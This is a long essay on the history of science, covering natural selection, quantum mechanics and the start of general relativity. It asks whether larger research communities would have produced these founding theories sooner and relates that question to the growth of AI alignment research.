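# Community size and duration behind founding scientific theories, and what they imply for AI alignment

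## What is counted: people, years and founding theories

A founding theory is the result, or set of results, that first gives a scientific field a shared framework. Quantum mechanics (1900–1927) did this for the physics of atoms and radiation, and general relativity (1907–1915) did it for the modern study of gravity. Mathematical population genetics (1918–1932) combined the rules of inheritance with natural selection. Information theory (1924–1948) gave engineers a general mathematics of communication, and early molecular biology (1935–1966) traced heredity to the structure of molecules. Each theory is usually described as the work of a few people over many years.

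If that story is right, having more people might have brought the theory sooner, provided that the work could be done in parallel or that each newcomer was another chance for someone to have the idea. But it might not have helped if each step depended on the one before it, or if nobody yet knew which question to ask. This matters for deciding how fast a young field should grow.

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, including systems more capable than people, whose work users may be unable to check. Many alignment researchers say the field still lacks a shared framework, so some look to the history of older sciences.

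### Fields with and without a paradigm

The usual terms, paradigm and normal science, come from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* by the historian of science Thomas Kuhn (1962). Kuhn called an achievement a paradigm if it was striking enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems. Newton's *Opticks* is one of his examples. He also used the word more broadly, for all the theory, exemplary results and standards that such a group shares, and this sense is more useful for comparing fields. Normal science is research inside a paradigm. The entry *Thomas Kuhn* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to doing a crossword, because the solver expects to find an answer by familiar methods and success depends mainly on skill.

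A preparadigmatic field has no such agreement. Kuhn's fullest example is electricity in the first half of the eighteenth century, when there were almost as many theories as important experimenters. One group of experimenters treated attraction as basic and repulsion as a kind of mechanical rebound. Another treated the two as equally basic, and both groups could explain little about conduction. A third group thought electricity was a fluid, which explained conduction better than it explained attraction and repulsion. Several of its members tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge that at least two people developed independently in the 1740s. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to persuade other experimenters to accept his theory, although it still could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other.

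In Kuhn's account, writers on electricity before Franklin kept restating first principles for rival schools. With no agreed theory to identify which facts mattered, they gathered facts almost at random. A newcomer to such a field would seem to add less than a newcomer to a mature one, because there is no common stock of puzzles to divide up. But more people can mean more schools, and the Leyden jar came from one school pursuing an odd idea that its rivals had no reason to try. Kuhn's history fits both readings, and he did not try to measure either effect.

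An anomaly is a reliable observation that the accepted theory cannot explain. In 1895 Wilhelm Röntgen noticed a screen glowing some distance from a shielded cathode-ray tube, though everything he knew about his apparatus implied that the screen should stay dark. He investigated the glow for seven weeks and discovered X-rays. At least one other investigator had seen the same glow but had not discovered X-rays. Kuhn called it a crisis when anomalies pile up and researchers lose confidence in a paradigm. A new paradigm may then replace the old one.

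Quantum mechanics and general relativity belong partly to that second pattern. Physics already had a paradigm in 1900, so these theories replaced a framework for the discipline while founding new fields within it. Kuhn made an exception for fields such as biochemistry, which arose by recombining mature specialties, and molecular biology looks much like one of these. The founders of all these fields could rely on dependable measurements and established mathematics, so founding a field that starts with less is probably harder.

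Kuhn came to doubt the word "preparadigmatic". In a postscript written in 1969, he granted that rival schools have paradigms of their own. He now thought that a maturing field acquires a different kind of paradigm, one that identifies puzzles and gives clues to their solution. Mature and immature fields then differ less in whether they have a framework than in how much work it can support. People disagree about whether alignment is preparadigmatic in this sense.

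### Three counts of people

In the same postscript, Kuhn described scientific communities as nested: all natural scientists, then professions such as physics or chemistry, then subfields, and finally specialties of perhaps a hundred people, occasionally far fewer. He added that a revolution might involve a community of fewer than twenty-five. These numbers were informed impressions, from a time when sociologists were still working out how to trace a specialty through citations, conference attendance and the circulation of drafts.

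Three nested counts are enough for comparing founding theories.

- **Profession:** everyone with training in the wider discipline.
- **Active authors:** the people publishing on the problem itself.
- **Core contributors:** the people whose results the founding theory needed.

One historian may say that a handful of people made a theory and another that thousands did. Both may be right, because the first is counting core contributors and the second is counting the whole profession. A profession can also double in size without adding anyone who works on the problem that matters.

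Names of subjects are a poor guide to which people to count. Kuhn pointed out that no community of physicists existed before the mid-nineteenth century, when parts of mathematics and of natural philosophy merged, though people had studied what is now physics for much longer. He advised finding the group of people first and then asking what they shared.

### Three clocks

The wait is the number of calendar years from the first clear statement of a problem to the founding theory. Incubation is the number of years a founder worked on the idea before publishing it in finished form. Consolidation is the period afterwards, when other people extend, test and teach the theory.

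None of these spans has exact endpoints. Kuhn's example is oxygen. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in 1774 and took it for nitrous oxide, then in 1775 for an unusually pure kind of common air. Antoine Lavoisier recognised it as a distinct gas by 1777, but believed for the rest of his life that it contained a "principle of acidity". Kuhn concluded that chemists discovered oxygen between 1774 and about 1777, and that any more exact date is arbitrary. An uncertainty of three years hardly matters to a wait of twenty-five years, but it would matter a lot to general relativity's span of eight.

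### Darwin and Wallace

How long Charles Darwin took to develop the theory of natural selection depends heavily on the start date chosen. In the theory, more creatures are born than can survive, so inherited variations that help their owners survive and breed become more common, and over many generations new species form. *Mind the gap* (van Wyhe, 2007) traces the steps of his work through his notebooks, journal and letters. Darwin began work on the origin of species in 1837. On 28 September 1838 he read Thomas Malthus's essay on population, and the mechanism took shape soon after. He wrote a 35-page sketch in 1842 and a 230-page essay in 1844, but did not turn to the subject full time until September 1854. Members of the Linnean Society of London heard a first account on 1 July 1858 (Linda Hall Library, *Charles Darwin*), and *On the Origin of Species* came out in November 1859.

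| Clock starts at | Years to the 1858 reading | Years to the *Origin* |
|---|---|---|
| Work on species, 1837 | 21 | 22 |
| Reading Malthus, 1838 | 20 | 21 |
| First sketch, 1842 | 16 | 17 |
| Long essay, 1844 | 14 | 15 |
| Full-time work, 1854 | 4 | 5 |

The incubation lasted twenty or twenty-one years by the definition above, but Darwin spent much of that time on other work. Between 1839 and 1846 he published ten books, mostly about the *Beagle* voyage. He then expected to spend some months, perhaps a year, on marine animals, but worked on barnacles until 1854. His forecasts in 1845 implied that he would finish a book on species in about 1853. Van Wyhe estimates that the large work Darwin was writing in 1858 would have been ready around 1860, and barnacles and illness account for the difference.

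Many historians have given a different account. Adrian Desmond and James Moore, for instance, argued in their 1991 biography that Darwin delayed publishing the theory because he feared for his respectability. The documents support van Wyhe, at least on whether Darwin hid his belief that species change. Nearly thirty people knew of it, not counting his children, and he paid the village schoolmaster to copy out the 1844 essay. He was more guarded about natural selection itself. He also still had problems to solve, including how selection could produce sterile insects, which leave no offspring.

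If van Wyhe is right, someone taking over the barnacle research might have saved Darwin more time than another theorist of species would have. Even that is uncertain, because he learned a great deal about natural variation from studying barnacles.

Meanwhile Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist working in the Malay Archipelago, reached the same mechanism. According to *Uma Carta que mudou a história* (Escobar, 2008), the idea came to him in February 1858 during a bout of malaria, after years of thinking about species. He wrote it down once the fever dropped and sent it to Darwin. The Linnean Society heard his paper alongside Darwin's that July. Wallace's theory went from idea to announcement in about five months, compared with twenty years for Darwin's.

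The number of people also depends on who qualifies. A count of active authors in 1857 would have included Wallace, who had published on the appearance of new species in 1855, but missed Darwin, who had not yet published on natural selection. There are two core contributors, or three if Malthus is included. His essay supplied something Darwin needed, but it predates the problem as Darwin framed it. A sensible rule is to count only contributions made after the start of the wait and to treat older results as material that was already available.

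The wait for a theory is also hard to measure because it depends on the start date chosen. On the web forum LessWrong, a reply to johnswentworth's *Examples of Highly Counterfactual Discoveries?* (2024) quotes lines by the Roman poet Lucretius about early creatures that died out because they could not feed or breed. Starting from Lucretius would make the wait for natural selection about nineteen centuries. A start date is useful only if people could work on the question at the time.

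Consolidation took much longer than the other stages. Biologists were still joining natural selection to genetics in the 1930s, about seventy years after the *Origin*. That work produced population genetics, itself a founding theory.

### Counterfactual delay

Counterfactual delay is how much later a theory would have come if its actual discoverer had not found it. For natural selection, it looks close to zero. When Darwin received Wallace's manuscript, he wrote to the geologist Charles Lyell on 18 June 1858, "I never saw a more striking coincidence". He wrote to Lyell again on 25 June, saying that everything in Wallace's sketch was set out more fully in Darwin's own essay of 1844.

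Wallace found the mechanism by himself, but he knew that Darwin was working on the problem. They had exchanged letters about species, and in January 1858 Wallace told a friend that Darwin was preparing a great work that might save him the trouble of writing more. Wallace's sketch was also no substitute for the *Origin*. Darwin remarked to Lyell that all the labour lay in applying the theory, and nobody knows how long Wallace would have needed to assemble a comparable case. The argument that persuaded biologists may therefore have been delayed much longer than the idea itself, for which the delay was short.

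Independent discoveries of this kind are common. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, cited a list of about 150 that the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas had compiled in 1922. From these he hypothesized that a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and an appreciable number of investigators are working on the problem. He did not say how many investigators are needed. As the historian John Hedley Brooke explains, Merton also held that discoveries made by only one person would have been made by others too if the first had not forestalled them.

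That extension is hard to test. A discovery with rivals supports it, and the lack of rivals can always be explained by saying that they gave up when they saw the result in print. For the same reason, the absence of known rivals doesn't show that a discovery would otherwise have been long delayed. Lists of multiples also leave out the discoveries that nobody duplicated, so they don't show what share of discoveries were multiples.

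Lost discoveries give better evidence, because they show how long other people took to reach the same result without help. Gregor Mendel worked out the basic rules of inheritance in 1865. Biologists ignored them for thirty-five years, until several researchers found them again. The community went without Mendel's result for that time, so the interval roughly measures how long others took to find the rules themselves.

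Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, proposed three tests for whether a discovery could have come earlier than it did: the methods must already have existed, scientists of the time must have been able to understand the result, and they must have been able to see why it mattered. Their example is genetic recombination in bacteria, a form of sexual reproduction. Joshua Lederberg and Edward Tatum found it in 1946, although the experiment was feasible in principle by 1908. Bacteriologists believed that bacteria reproduce only by dividing, and geneticists preferred larger organisms. More bacteriologists with the same training would probably not have found it sooner. The case for a 38-year delay is weaker than these dates suggest, because the techniques of 1946 reveal recombination in only about five per cent of strains of *E. coli*, the species Lederberg and Tatum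 used. Somebody who tried in 1908 could easily have picked the wrong strain and given up.

Even a well-measured delay does not settle whether a field should grow, because it measures the loss from removing one person, and the gain from adding a hundred others may be quite different. The same number of years also counts for more in some periods than in others. *Which scientific discovery was most ahead of its time*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that gaining a decade in the twentieth century is about as impressive as gaining half a century in ancient Greece.

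### Why these five cases

People who argue about alignment cite several of the five theories. On LessWrong, one of the main forums for that argument, johnswentworth gave a tentative list of discoveries that nobody else was close to making. He put Claude Shannon's information theory first because the nearest earlier work was some twenty years old. The list also includes Einstein's special relativity, but not general relativity. One reply objected that the fields may have been ready for these discoveries and that competitors may simply have been too late to publish.

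All five theories succeeded, so we cannot tell from them alone how often a small group works for years and finds nothing. Their communities differed in size. Only a handful of people worked on Einstein's problem of gravity before 1915, while theorists and laboratories in several countries worked on the physics of the atom.

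## Quantum mechanics, 1900–1927

Quantum mechanics is the theory of atoms, electrons and light. In older physics, an electron had a definite path and could have any energy. In quantum mechanics, an electron bound in an atom can have only certain energies, and the theory predicts only how likely each measurement result is. Its founding papers appeared from 1900 to 1927, and *The Birth of Quantum Mechanics* (Küçük, 2025) covers that period in order. Very few people worked on the problem in the first ten years. By the last two years, enough people worked on it that several of the main results each came from two people at nearly the same time.

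### Many physicists, few of them working on quanta

Wróblewski (2000), in *Physics in 1900*, combined two independent estimates of how many physicists held posts at universities and similar schools in 1900. He took the larger figure for each country, which gave 1,083, then added countries that both estimates had missed, for a total of about 1,100. Germany and the United States had 195 each, the British Empire 171 and France 145. As a check, he counted the authors in *Science Abstracts*, a journal that summarised new papers, and got slightly under 1,200 after removing the engineers.

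Only about 2 per cent of that year's papers dealt with X-rays and radioactivity, the "new physics" of the time. Most of the others reported routine measurements. More than 800 people attended the first International Congress of Physics in Paris in August 1900, which included talks on the radiation of hot bodies, the subject from which quantum theory came. Max Planck, a professor in Berlin, attended, and two months later he presented his own formula for that radiation. In 1910 the physicist Felix Auerbach published a table of the achievements of physics, with 69 entries for the year 1900. It included Planck's formula but not the theory behind it.

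There were still few papers on quanta in 1909. Wróblewski (2010), in *Physics 1909*, found 2,159 papers by 1,595 authors in that year's *Science Abstracts*, of which 1,679 were experimental, 366 were theoretical and 114 were reviews. The few on quanta or relativity were listed among other topics, mainly under "general physics". On this measure the profession had grown by about a third in nine years, but almost none of the growth had gone into work on quanta. Far fewer than 366 papers were about the theory of quanta.

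The first international conference on quanta met in Brussels from 30 October to 3 November 1911. The industrial chemist Ernest Solvay paid for it. According to *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads*, the idea came from Planck and the physical chemist Walther Nernst, who around 1910 thought the difficulties over radiation and specific heats had become serious enough to need a meeting. *The Solvay Councils, de Broglie's brothers, and the development of wave-particle duality* (2024) reports that Solvay sent twenty invitations on 15 June, while Klein's *Einstein, Specific Heats, and the Early Quantum Theory* (1965) puts the number invited at "some 25". Eighteen scientists came, according to *On the first Solvay Congress in 1911* (2011).

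The organisers of the 1911 Solvay Conference wanted eminent people, so the number of guests, eighteen, doesn't measure how many authors were actively working on quanta. Marie Curie, for instance, attended but worked on radioactivity. *Lord Kelvin's Second Cloud* (2026) points out that the proceedings also show how hard many of the guests still found it to accept the quantum hypothesis. The profession had well over a thousand members in 1911, but those convinced that quanta were a fundamental problem would probably have fitted in one meeting room.

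### From Planck's formula to Bohr's atom

A black body absorbs all the light that falls on it, and when heated it glows with a spectrum that depends only on its temperature. In 1896 Wilhelm Wien found a formula for this spectrum. Planck gave it a theoretical basis in 1899, but measurements in Berlin then disagreed with it at long wavelengths. On 19 October 1900 Planck presented a corrected formula that fitted. In modern notation, the energy per unit volume and unit frequency is

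u(ν, T) = (8πhν³/c³) × 1/(e^(hν/kT) − 1)

where ν is the frequency, T the temperature, c the speed of light and k a constant from the theory of gases. The new quantity was h, now known as Planck's constant.

Planck had guessed the formula, and on 14 December he presented a derivation. He treated the walls of the body as a set of oscillators and used a counting method from Ludwig Boltzmann's theory of gases, which required him to divide the oscillators' total energy into equal portions of size hν. He later called this "a purely formal assumption". Kuhn argued in 1978 that Planck had not meant that an oscillator's energy really comes in portions. Darrigol's *The Historians' Disagreements over the Meaning of Planck's Quantum* compares other historians' replies, and Kragh, in *Max Planck*, thinks there is evidence on both sides. Planck published nothing on black-body radiation between 1901 and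 1906, and very few physicists showed interest in how he had justified his formula.

Albert Einstein, then a patent clerk in Bern, proposed in 1905 that light itself comes in portions of energy E = hν. He argued from Wien's formula, which holds at high frequencies, so his proposal depended less on Planck's derivation than the dates suggest. In 1907 he did build on Planck, applying the average energy that Planck's theory assigns to an oscillator to the vibrating atoms of a solid. This explained why some solids, when cold, need unusually little heat to warm by a degree. Nernst's measurements of specific heats later supported the idea. Nernst thought they showed that the quantum hypothesis worked outside the subject for which Planck had introduced it, and he wanted the Brussels conference to make more physicists and chemists aware of this.

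The participants in Brussels still did not believe that quanta had anything to do with the structure of atoms. Niels Bohr, a young Dane who had been working in Manchester, made that connection in 1913. He needed Planck's constant, and he also needed the atomic nucleus, which Ernest Rutherford had proposed only in 1911. In Rutherford's atom the electrons circle a tiny nucleus, and by the classical laws they should radiate away their energy and fall into it. Bohr postulated that an electron can occupy only certain orbits, and that it does not radiate while it stays in one of them. When it drops from an orbit of energy E₂ to one of energy E₁, the atom emits light of frequency ν, where

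hν = E₂ − E₁

For hydrogen, Bohr found energies proportional to −1/n², for n = 1, 2, 3, and so on. The differences between these energies reproduce the frequencies of hydrogen's spectral lines, which physicists had previously described only with a numerical rule. According to Kragh, this work began the research programme that eventually led to quantum mechanics.

Bohr's model dealt with circular orbits. In Munich, Arnold Sommerfeld extended it in 1916 with a general condition:

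∮ p dq = nh

Here q is a coordinate of the electron and p is the matching momentum. The integral adds up momentum times distance over one cycle of the motion, and the total must be a whole-number multiple of h. Applying this rule to each coordinate separately allowed elliptical orbits and accounted for the fine splitting of hydrogen's lines, but the result depends on the choice of coordinates. That same year Karl Schwarzschild and Paul Epstein showed how to choose them, using methods that astronomers had developed for planetary orbits.

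Historians call the result the old quantum theory. It worked for hydrogen and ionized helium, which each have one electron, but failed for ordinary helium, which has two, and for much of the Zeeman effect, the splitting of spectral lines by a magnetic field.

### From orbits to matrices

The solution came from work on dispersion, the bending of different colours of light by different amounts in glass. Classical physics explained dispersion by treating electrons as small oscillators that respond most strongly to light near their own frequency. This does not work for Bohr's atom, because an electron's orbital frequency is generally not a frequency that the atom absorbs. Rudolf Ladenburg took a first step in 1921, then worked on the problem with Fritz Reiche, whose textbook of quantum theory is the subject of *Fritz Reiche's 1921 Quantum Theory Textbook*. In 1924 Bohr's assistant Hendrik Kramers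 found a general formula that no longer referred to orbits and contained only quantities that belong to jumps between two states. Kramers and Werner Heisenberg, a 23-year-old from Göttingen who was visiting Copenhagen, then extended the formula to light that an atom scatters at a changed frequency. John Van Vleck was doing similar work in Minnesota.

Heisenberg had already struggled with both the Zeeman effect and helium, and Heisenberg-Gesellschaft's *The Development of Quantum Mechanics 1925–1927* credits those struggles with making him alert to the crisis in atomic theory by early 1925. That summer he did for all of mechanics what Kramers had done for dispersion. In place of an electron's position he put a table of numbers, with one entry qₙₘ for each pair of states n and m. The size of the entry determines how strongly the atom radiates when it jumps between the two. To find the table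 for position squared, he used the rule

(q²)ₙₘ = Σₖ qₙₖ qₖₘ

which sums over every intermediate state k. The rule comes from the spectra. The frequency of the jump from n to k and the frequency of the jump from k to m add up to the frequency of the jump from n to m, so each product oscillates at the right rate for its place in the table. An odd consequence follows for two different quantities: their product depends on the order in which one multiplies them.

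Heisenberg was unsure of the paper and left it to Max Born, the professor of theoretical physics at Göttingen, to decide whether it was worth submitting. The journal received it on 29 July 1925. Born recognised the multiplication rule as the one mathematicians use for matrices, which almost no physicist had studied. He later recalled asking Wolfgang Pauli to help him develop the idea. Pauli, who had been a student with Heisenberg in Munich, refused, and Born turned to his former student Pascual Jordan, who was 22. Their paper went off on 27 September. Its central equation is

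pq − qp = h/2πi

where p is the matrix for momentum, q is the matrix for position, and i is the square root of −1. The right-hand side is shorthand for a matrix that has h/2πi in every place on its diagonal and zero everywhere else.

For ordinary numbers, pq equals qp, so the left-hand side would be zero. The equation therefore fixes exactly how far atomic quantities depart from ordinary ones. Because h is only about 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, the departure is far too small to notice in a thrown ball. The matrices must also be infinite, with a row and a column for every state, because for any finite pair the diagonal entries of pq − qp add up to zero, while those on the right-hand side do not.

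This equation is a good example of a serial step. Heisenberg's paper contained its diagonal part, which he had reached by rewriting Sommerfeld's condition in the style of dispersion theory. Born guessed that the remaining entries were zero, and Jordan proved it. All three then set out the theory systematically in a longer paper, submitted on 16 November. Meanwhile, Pauli used matrices to derive the energies of hydrogen. The algebra was difficult, but it showed that the new theory could reproduce Bohr's result.

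In Cambridge, Paul Dirac had seen proofs of Heisenberg's paper that August through his supervisor, Ralph Fowler. Working alone, he reached the same equation by a different route. He noticed that pq − qp behaves like the Poisson bracket of nineteenth-century mechanics, which gave him a method for turning a classical problem into a quantum one. He submitted his paper in November too.

### Waves, probability and uncertainty

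A second route owed little to the first. In 1924 Louis de Broglie argued in his Paris thesis that if light waves can act like particles, particles should have waves, with a wavelength of h divided by the momentum. The idea needed Einstein's light quantum and his special relativity but nothing from Bohr's followers after 1913. Einstein drew attention to it, and Erwin Schrödinger, a 38-year-old professor in Zurich, looked for the equation that such waves obey. He began publishing in January 1926. For the electron in hydrogen the equation is

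∇²ψ + (2m/K²)(E + e²/r)ψ = 0, with K = h/2π

The wave ψ has a value at every point around the nucleus, and ∇²ψ measures how its value at a point differs from the average nearby. E is the energy, m and e are the electron's mass and charge, and r is its distance from the nucleus. For most negative values of E, every solution grows without limit somewhere. The exceptions are exactly the energies that Bohr had found in 1913. Physicists already knew how to solve equations of this kind, so most found Schrödinger's version far easier to use than matrices.

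In March 1926, Schrödinger argued that matrix mechanics and wave mechanics were equivalent. Carl Eckart, in California, submitted a similar argument three months later without knowing of Schrödinger's. Most scholars now consider both proofs incomplete and credit the mathematician John von Neumann with completing the proof over the next few years.

Physicists still did not know what ψ described. Schrödinger hoped it was something physical, such as a smeared-out electric charge. In two papers on collisions, submitted in June and July 1926, Born gave the answer that physicists kept. A wave that represents a stream of particles spreads in all directions after it meets an atom, yet each particle goes one way. Born took the square of the wave's size in a given direction as the probability that a particle goes that way. Following the historian Mara Beller, Joas (2025) uses the episode in *The Role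 of Applications in the History of Quantum Mechanics* to argue that applications helped make the theory, since Born was trying to solve the collision problem and had not set out to settle what the theory meant. Born also had to use Schrödinger's wave, because matrix mechanics offered no convenient way to describe a collision.

Heisenberg's uncertainty relation followed in early 1927. In the form now standard, the spread Δq in a particle's position and the spread Δp in its momentum satisfy

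Δp Δq ≥ h/4π

This follows from the Born–Jordan equation and Born's probability rule, so it could hardly have come before the second half of 1926. At the fifth Solvay conference, in October 1927, Born and Heisenberg declared quantum mechanics a closed theory whose basic assumptions no longer needed changing. Einstein disagreed, and many of those who had built the theory expected another upheaval soon.

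### Was Heisenberg the founder?

Heisenberg, who received the 1932 Nobel Prize "for the creation of quantum mechanics", probably did much of the work before and after his ten days on the island of Helgoland in June 1925. In the popular story, he went to the nearly pollen-free island because of hay fever and founded the theory there in a night of calculation. The historian Ryan Dahn criticises this story in Physics Today's *Demythologizing quantum history* (2025). The story's main source is Heisenberg's 1969 memoir, and he warns in its preface that it is not accurate in every detail. His letters to Pauli show that he doubted the theory that June and July.

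Heisenberg's paper was also very hard to follow. The physicist Steven Weinberg, who dated the birth of quantum mechanics to Helgoland, called it "pure magic" and said he had never understood the reasons for its mathematical steps. One historical account of the 1920s takes a 46-page chapter to explain the paper's fifteen pages. According to Physics Today, the theory became recognisable to a modern physicist only in Born and Jordan's paper. Heisenberg seems to have partly agreed, since he wrote to both men that he was sorry they had not shared the Nobel Prize.

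Dahn is right about the theory as a whole, but less clearly right about the first step. Born had been looking for a new mechanics for some time and did not find the multiplication rule himself, though he recognised it as soon as he saw it. Heisenberg made only part of the theory, but how long the others would have needed without him is a separate question. We can estimate this roughly from Schrödinger's equation, which arrived about six months after Heisenberg's paper by a route that did not depend on it. Without Heisenberg, a working theory of the atom would probably have been delayed by less than a year.

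A strict list of core contributors would include about a dozen names: Planck, Einstein, Bohr, Sommerfeld, Kramers, Heisenberg, Born, Jordan, Pauli, Dirac, de Broglie and Schrödinger. Ladenburg, Epstein and a few others could arguably be added. Joas speaks of several dozen actors, which is reasonable if one includes those who tested the theory on molecules, metals and nuclei while its principles were still being worked out. Textbooks usually omit one of them, Lucy Mensing, who was in Göttingen in 1925 and may have been the first to apply the new theory to diatomic molecules.

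### Two hundred young researchers

The wider community was larger and younger. In 1925 Jordan, Heisenberg, Dirac and Pauli were all in their early or mid-twenties, and contemporaries called the new theory *Knabenphysik*, boys' physics. In a project of the same name, the historian Alexei Kojevnikov describes the new discipline as two hundred graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from many countries. They moved mainly between Sommerfeld's institute in Munich, Born's in Göttingen and Bohr's in Copenhagen, which opened in 1921. Eckert (2001) names the same three as the leading centres. Heisenberg took his doctorate with Sommerfeld, worked for Born, and went to Copenhagen on a fellowship, all before he turned 24.

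*Revisiting the Forman Thesis* (2022) describes work on quantum mechanics as a large collective enterprise but "not exactly a coordinated effort", with no individual leader able to stay in charge. Copenhagen was where physicists heard results before they were in print, and they also passed around proof sheets. A journal could print a paper two or three months after receiving it, and another author might already be citing it a month later.

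Published counts of the early papers on quantum mechanics differ slightly. Physics Today reports an estimate of "almost 200" for 1925 to 1927. The abstract of Kojevnikov's talk at UBC Chemistry gives "more than 200" within eighteen months of Heisenberg's first paper, and the publisher's description of his book, *The Copenhagen Network*, gives the same number for 1925 to 1927. His statistics are based on a bibliography of early quantum mechanics that he and a colleague, Novik, published in 1989.

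Eighteen months from July 1925 end in January 1927, and what the historian Max Jammer called an avalanche of applications came in 1927, so a full count to December 1927 should be well above one that stops in January. Most likely "1925 to 1927" is a loose label for the shorter period, and both totals cover much the same papers, with small differences over which applications to include. About two hundred papers by early 1927 is a fair figure. The two hundred young researchers are a separate count, and some of them must have published little on the new theory in those months, since Heisenberg, Born, Jordan, Dirac and Schrödinger wrote several papers each.

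### Did the network save time?

The best evidence that the community helped comes from the autumn of 1925. Born and Jordan finished their paper sixty days after Heisenberg's reached the journal, and the three men's joint paper took another fifty. Heisenberg did not know what a matrix was. Had he been working alone at a provincial university, he might have needed a year or more to find out, or might have dropped the idea. At Göttingen, Born recognised the mathematics, and when Pauli declined to help, he could ask Jordan. This supports having people with different training within reach of one another, whether the group has ten members or two hundred.

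Schrödinger and Dirac are the obvious counterexamples, since both worked largely alone. Dirac is the weaker example because he depended on the network for his problem, which he found in proof sheets he received before the paper was published, although he solved it by himself. Schrödinger is the stronger example because he worked outside the three centres. He started from de Broglie's idea, and by the end of January 1926 he had an equation that gave the energies of hydrogen. If Göttingen and Copenhagen had produced nothing in 1925, physicists would still have had a usable theory early the next year. The network therefore seems to have sped up the mathematics by only months.

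The size of the community probably saved more time on what came next. Schrödinger misinterpreted his wave function, and Born corrected him within six months. Eckart's duplicate proof suggests that by 1926 some problems had more people than they needed, as Merton's account of multiple discovery would predict. But once physicists had the equations, there were plenty of other problems they could work on in parallel. Two hundred papers in eighteen months covered atoms, molecules, collisions and radiation.

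Quantum mechanics arrived in 1925, twenty-five years after Planck's work of 1900, but in 1900 neither he nor anyone else had stated the problem. Counting from 1911, when the physicists in Brussels discussed it openly, it took fourteen years, and counting from Bohr's atom, twelve. Much of the time before 1911 looks like neglect. Einstein was nearly alone in thinking that quanta were real, and a few more theorists of his ability might have brought the specific-heat argument or the Brussels meeting forward. It is harder to see how they could have brought Bohr's atom forward, because it depended on the discovery of the nucleus.

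The evidence from 1913 to 1925 is mixed on whether more people would have sped up the work. Bohr, Sommerfeld, Kramers and Heisenberg each built on the previous one's work, which limits how much extra people could have helped. But theorists also spent much of that time trying to make orbits work for one atom after another, and they gave up on orbits only after those attempts had failed. More people might have reached those failures sooner, but they might also have found more ways to patch the old theory and kept it in use longer.

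The First World War may also help explain the length of those twelve years, though the fighting itself can account for at most four of them, and probably fewer. The war took young physicists out of research and killed some of them, including Henry Moseley, whose X-ray measurements had supported Bohr's model. It also cut off correspondence between the two sides. But theoretical work continued, and Sommerfeld, Epstein and Schwarzschild all published their main contributions in the middle of the war.

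The war also affected where people went afterwards. The former Allies boycotted German science, and inflation wiped out the savings that young academics in Germany and Austria had relied on. Denmark had been neutral, and its economy was stable. Dahn's review of Kojevnikov's book in Physics Today, *Something rotten in the state of Denmark* (2023), accepts the book's argument that these conditions explain the rise of Copenhagen better than Bohr's personal magnetism. Heisenberg, Jordan and Friedrich Hund all worked in Copenhagen on fellowships from the American Rockefeller Foundation.

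That explains why the network had its centre in Denmark, but it may not have made the network larger. Kojevnikov told a history of science congress, iCHSTM (2013), that the fellowships were a temporary substitute for the post of *Privatdozent*, the junior lectureship that inflation had undermined at German universities. If so, part of the new money only replaced careers that had disappeared. Some of it was additional. Professors in Germany kept liveable salaries, a new emergency fund paid for research, and officials wanted to hire people in atomic physics because it was new, according to *Revisiting the Forman Thesis*. Berlin had Einstein, Planck and its own Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, which the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science describes as an early attempt at a dedicated institute for quantum research. But Einstein at first ran that institute from his apartment,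 and it had no stream of young visitors like Bohr's.

In 1971 the historian Paul Forman argued that German physicists faced a public hostile to mechanical reasoning after Germany's defeat in the First World War, and that many adapted by giving up strict causality before the new theory gave them grounds to. This cultural pressure could have made a theory of probabilities easier to accept in Göttingen. It does not explain the work of Dirac, who was in Cambridge, and it explains little about why the equations arrived in 1925 rather than 1920. Dispersion theory explains the timing better, because Kramers did not publish his formula until 1924 and Heisenberg needed about a year to see how else it could be used.

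## General relativity, 1907–1915

General relativity is Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. Isaac Newton had treated gravity as a force that acts instantly across any distance. In Einstein's theory, matter and energy curve space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest path it can through curved space and time. Einstein began working on the theory in 1907 and published the finished equations in November 1915.

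### From free fall to curved geometry

Special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, allows no influence to travel faster than light, but gravity in Newton's theory acts instantly. If the Sun vanished, the Earth would leave its orbit at once under Newton's law, but only after about eight minutes if gravity travels at the speed of light. Most physicists who noticed the conflict expected to resolve it by treating gravity as one more field within special relativity, like electromagnetism.

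In 1907, while still a clerk at the patent office in Bern, Einstein realised that a person in free fall feels no weight, because everything nearby falls at the same rate. A person in a rocket that accelerates at 9.81 metres per second per second feels as heavy as on Earth. According to Einstein's equivalence principle, nobody inside a small enough laboratory can tell whether it is accelerating in this way or standing on Earth. A beam of light crossing the accelerating rocket curves relative to the floor, so gravity must also bend light.

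For the next four years he published nothing else on gravity, according to daviddarling.info. Janssen and Renn (2015), in *History*, date his serious work on gravity to after 1909, when he left the patent office for a professorship in Zurich. In 1911, by then in Prague, he realised that astronomers could check the bending of light by observing stars close to the edge of the Sun. He predicted 0.83 seconds of arc, half the value in the final theory, because he had not yet allowed for curved space. The calculation needed only the principle of 1907 and simple mathematics. Anyone who took that principle seriously could have done it in 1908, so the delay came from how Einstein spent his time.

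The next step did need mathematics that he lacked. On a spinning disc, measuring rods laid along the rim shrink, because special relativity shortens moving objects in their direction of motion. Rods laid along a radius keep their length. More rods therefore fit round the rim, and the circumference divided by the diameter comes to more than π. Euclid's geometry fails on the disc, and by the equivalence principle the forces felt there resemble gravity. In 1912 Einstein concluded that he needed the metric tensor, a table of numbers gᵢⱼ that turns small differences in coordinates into a separation in space and time:

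ds² = Σ gᵢⱼ dxᵢ dxⱼ

Here ds is the separation between two neighbouring events, and each dx is the difference in one of four coordinates, three for space and one for time. The table has sixteen entries, but only ten are independent because gᵢⱼ equals gⱼᵢ. Newton's theory describes gravity with one number at each point.

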